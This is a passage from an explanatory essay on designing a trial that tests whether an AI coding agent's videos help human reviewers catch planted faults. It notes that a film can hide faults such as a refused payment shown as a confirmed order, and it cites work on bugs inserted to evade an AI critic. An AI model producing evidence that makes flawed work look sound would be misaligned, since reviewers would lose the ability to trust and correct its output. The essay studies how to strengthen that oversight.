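| 7. Decision | The owner applies a rule written in step 1 | 96% | Hiring |

The reviewers record their confidence after each step, before anyone reacts, as witnesses should at a lineup. The rule in step 7 might be to accept the feature if it meets every essential requirement and the final confidence is at least 90%. In this example, the shop could stop after step 4 and save the second reviewer for riskier changes. Reviewing a spelling correction requires almost none of these steps. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and its parts may work less well together than they did separately.

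Confidence records can reveal a problem even before anyone knows which features were sound. When reviewers weigh evidence correctly, their average confidence that a feature is sound should stay about the same from one step to the next. In step 3, for example, confidence rises from 80% to 87% for 92 features and falls to zero for eight, so the average stays at 80%. If the film raises average confidence across all the features that reach step 5, including any it exposes as faulty, reviewers were either too doubtful before watching or too sure afterwards. Later customer complaints would help show which.

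### When the film should come first

The procedure above only delays the film, so a reviewer who has recorded 94% can still lower that estimate to zero when the film shows a fault. There is a strong argument against withholding a channel permanently. Good's theorem implies that an ideal reviewer would never gain by ignoring it, and people needed sound or video to spot political deepfakes. But the shop can safely leave out things that would be the same for good and bad work, such as a cheerful narrator.

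For some faults, it is a mistake even to delay using the page until after reading a written report. Suppose the new total appears three seconds late, after many customers have already pressed "pay". The order records could be perfect, and the report might say, correctly, that the total "updates automatically". A reviewer who has read that may wait for the number to change, while one who hasn't will behave more like a customer. The same goes for a layout that jumps, sound that lags behind a picture, or a button that charges twice when someone clicks it twice.

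Legal psychologists disagree about whether to start with the recording of an interview or its transcript. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 of them how they would assess a child's account of abuse, given a recording of the police interview, a transcript and the suspect's statement. The most popular order, chosen by 37%, was the transcript, the recording and then the statement. Another 31% would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Those who preferred to start with the recording called it the original and most accurate evidence. Others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

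Dror advises starting with the actual evidence, so a detective should watch security footage before reading what witnesses say about it. What counts as the actual evidence depends on the question. A film of the checkout page is the original record of what appeared on the screen, and any description of it is second-hand. But the film is only indirect evidence of what the shop charged, and the payment record is the original record of that. A reviewer who has to answer both questions can start with the live page for the first and the payment record for the second, and write down each answer before moving on.

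## Testing whether a channel helps reviewers

A company that wants to know how videos affect its reviewers' decisions should observe their reviews, because asking them whether videos help is unlikely to show this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience, and 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. But in an experiment reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 people accepted or rejected a proposed revision, and it made no clear difference whether the label credited AI or a person. The two studies involved different tasks, so their results don't strictly conflict.

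### Setting up the trial

Suppose a company builds checkout pages for online shops, and an AI agent writes most of the changes. The company collects 100 of these changes, and experts check that they are sound. The experts then plant one fault in each of 20 changes and record what it is. Next, the agent produces a written report and a video of every change, following the same instructions each time. It has to record the video after the experts plant the faults, or the video will show a different program from the one under review. If the agent notices a fault while recording and repairs it, the experts should replace that fault, because it would rarely reach a reviewer in practice.

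The company randomly assigns half its reviewers to the text alone (the report and the changed lines of code) and half to the same text plus the film. Each reviewer accepts or rejects 20 changes, gives a reason for each rejection, and states how likely each verdict is to be right. Software records the time they spend on each change.

Reviewers' reasons matter because a reviewer can reject a flawed change over something trivial without noticing the planted fault. Reviewers may also find real faults in changes that the experts thought were sound. An expert who doesn't know which group the reviewer was in should settle such cases.

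The company could instead have each reviewer judge some changes with films and some without. This would need fewer people because each reviewer serves as their own comparison. But photographs made claims more believable only when people also saw claims without photographs. If the company plans to attach a film to every change, a test with separate groups is closer to how reviewers will see the films.

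### Choosing the faults

A film can help with some faults, be irrelevant to others and make others harder to believe in. The trial needs all of these.

| Fault | What the film shows | Clue in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The new total appears three seconds late | The delay | Almost none |
| The discount takes ¥5 off a ¥6,000 lamp | A correct purchase in dollars | The code subtracts 5 in any currency |
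| The program ignores a refused payment and confirms the order | A confirmation page, though the agent's test card was refused | The lines that ignore the error |

Reviewers could spot the delay from the film. Both groups have the same evidence about the mistake with yen, because the film can't reveal it, so any difference between them on that fault suggests that the film changed how carefully people read. The film would hide the refused payment by making it look successful.

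Faults of this last sort are realistic. In *AIRA* (2026), an automated audit of six systems that a company had built with AI tools flagged 1,239 places where the code suppressed errors too broadly and 681 where it used a substitute when something failed. Not all of these are faults, and the audit doesn't show that people write such code less often. Security weaknesses are another good choice, since a recording of an ordinary purchase would almost never expose one. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub, 12.1% of which had at least one detectable weakness. Most of the planted faults should probably be more ordinary, because *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that studies most often report functional and stability bugs.

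Reviewers also need a fair chance of recognising each fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights passed their limits, when either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A person who has never worked in aviation would have the same difficulty, so the requirements should come with every submission.

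### An example with 100 submissions

Here are invented results for 100 judgments in each group.

| Measure | Text | Text and video |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes rejected (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Flawed changes accepted | 6 | 10 |
| Sound changes accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Sound changes rejected | 8 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts | 86% | 86% |
| d' | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| Mean confidence | 85% | 93% |
| Overconfidence | −1 point | +7 points |

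The percentage correct is the same because the video group accepted four more flawed changes and rejected four fewer sound ones. Both errors count equally in that percentage, but they wouldn't matter equally to customers. If accepting a sound change gains 1 unit and accepting a flawed one loses 3, as in the earlier example, the text group's total is 72 − 18 = 54 units and the video group's is 76 − 30 = 46.

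Most of the harm comes from the video group's greater tendency to accept changes. If the group had kept a d' of 1.81 but rejected changes without flaws as rarely as it actually did, it would have rejected about 11 flawed ones. Poorer discrimination therefore explains only about one of the four extra flawed changes it accepted. A stricter rule for accepting changes might prevent the rest.

The company should also break the results down by fault, because the totals depend on the mix. The same totals could come from these figures:

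| Effect of the film | Faults planted | Rejected with text | Rejected with text and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could reveal the fault | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Could not reveal it | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Would hide it | 6 | 5 | 1 |

If the experts had instead planted 14, 4 and 2 faults of these kinds, the same detection rates would have produced about 12 rejections with text and 14 with video, making video look helpful. Agents tend to repair visible faults while filming, so a trial with many such faults would overstate how much video helps.

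### One score for accuracy and confidence

The Brier score, which the forecasting tournament used, combines accuracy and confidence. Here it is the average squared gap between the confidence stated for each verdict and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. If everyone in a group reports its mean confidence every time, the scores are

text: 0.86 × (1 − 0.85)² + 0.14 × 0.85² = 0.1205

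text and video: 0.86 × (1 − 0.93)² + 0.14 × 0.93² = 0.1253.

The video group scores slightly worse because it reports more certainty when it is wrong. The difference looks tiny because the score squares overconfidence, and 0.07² is 0.0049.

The score also improves when reviewers are less confident in the verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the text group gave 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 57 were right, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 29 were right. Accuracy and mean confidence would be unchanged, but the score would improve to 0.1085. The score doesn't distinguish accepting a flawed change from rejecting a sound one, so the company still has to count accepted flaws separately.

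### How many reviewers the trial needs

With only 100 judgments per group, none of these results would be convincing. The share of flaws accepted rose from 30% to 50%, but with 20 flawed changes in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point increase is about 30 points.

The usual formula for the number of independent judgments per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

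p₁ and p₂ are the two shares the trial should be able to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the groups don't really differ, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, which is called its power. Telling 70% correct from 60% takes about 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 353 judgments per group.

Judgments by one reviewer aren't independent, since a careful person tends to be careful throughout. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample by

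1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of .05, the multiplier is 1.95. The company then needs about 688 judgments per group, or 35 reviewers. Medical researchers plan trials in the same way. *A cluster-randomised clinical trial comparing two cardiovascular health education strategies* started from 391 children per group, enough to tell 40% from 50%, and then allowed for the similarity of children at the same school.

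Thirty-five reviewers would be enough to compare overall accuracy, which is the measure that hid the problem. Only flawed changes show how many flaws people catch, and each reviewer sees about four. To tell 70% of flaws caught from 60%, the company would need about 102 reviewers per group. A fall from 70% to 50%, as in the example, would take about 26. (Both figures assume the same correlation of .05.)

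The trial also needs more reviewers to detect a change in confidence because each reviewer's ratings tend to be similar. In the research on lie detection, differences between people accounted for 46% of the variation in confidence. If ratings from the same reviewer have a correlation of .46 and the standard deviation is 15 points, the trial would need 27 reviewers per group to detect a rise in confidence from 85% to 93%. It would need only three per group if all the ratings were independent.

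Adding reviewers can't make up for planting too few faults. If the company plants only 20, the result may depend on the peculiarities of those 20.

### Earlier trials with planted errors

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a similar trial on AI advice. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, from duplicated code to logic errors, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Some developers started without a review, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem.

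Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether they had ChatGPT's review or no help. Those with its review focused on the lines it mentioned. Neither kind of ready-made review saved time or raised confidence, so extra material doesn't always make reviewers more confident. But every program contained at least one planted problem, and people rated their confidence from 1 to 5, so we can't use the results to calculate d' or measure overconfidence. The experiment by Singh and colleagues included both correct and incorrect revisions. People accepted more of the incorrect ones when the code was complex, which suggests balancing code complexity between the text and video groups.

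A test can also change only the presentation, as Di Biase et al. (2018) did when they compared reviews of the same code change shown whole or in parts. They measured the defects reviewers found, their false alarms and the time they took.

Medical trials show why the order of the errors matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A company whose agent is usually right could begin its own test with a run of sound changes, because reviewers who expect a fault from the start may be more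 alert than they are at work.

In medicine, too, asking reviewers for their opinions is a poor substitute for testing them with planted errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 doctors checked 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

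### A rule for the decision

The company should write its decision rule before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever measure favours the film. It might show reviewers the film before they give a verdict only if

- the 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of more than 10 percentage points in the share of flaws accepted,
- overconfidence rises by no more than 5 points, and
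- the value of the decisions, including any reviewing time saved, is at least as high as with text alone.

In the example, the film fails the first two tests and would pass the third only if it saved time worth at least 8 units per 100 changes. The company could still show the film after reviewers record a first verdict, in case it reveals a fault they missed.

A small trial may find no significant difference in accepted flaws and still fail this rule because its confidence interval is too wide. The rule is meant to reject such a trial, which hasn't shown that the film is safe. The 10-point limit is a matter of judgment, and a company that handles payments should probably set a lower limit than one that designs greeting cards.

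### Limits of the trial

Planted faults aren't a fair sample of the faults agents produce. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural bugs and harder for people to catch. But the natural bugs came from code in which someone had already spotted a problem, which made them unusually easy to catch. In its own test, the company could include some faults that customers reported after reviewers had approved the change. These would at least be natural and easy to miss.

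Reviewers also behave differently when they expect faults. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases had been added. They missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways, but the result fits many laboratory experiments in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. If only 2% of an agent's changes are flawed, a trial in which 20% are flawed will probably make reviewers look better than they are. It could also understate the harm from a film if people who expect faults are harder to reassure.

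The company could copy the hospital and plant faults in everyday work, with reviewers' consent and a technical block to keep the faults from reaching customers. But regularly planting faults can change how people review. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that adding test cases to a simulated screening task shifted people's tendency to favor one answer over the other, but found no convincing evidence that it made them better at telling cases apart.

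Planting faults in everyday work is also slow. If 35 reviewers, split between the two groups, each get one planted fault a month, it takes about seven months to collect enough judgments to detect a drop from 70% to 50% in the share of faults caught. By then the company may have a new version of the agent that makes different mistakes and produces better films. The company could keep the old version running until the trial ends, or pool results across versions and accept that they may not apply to the latest one.
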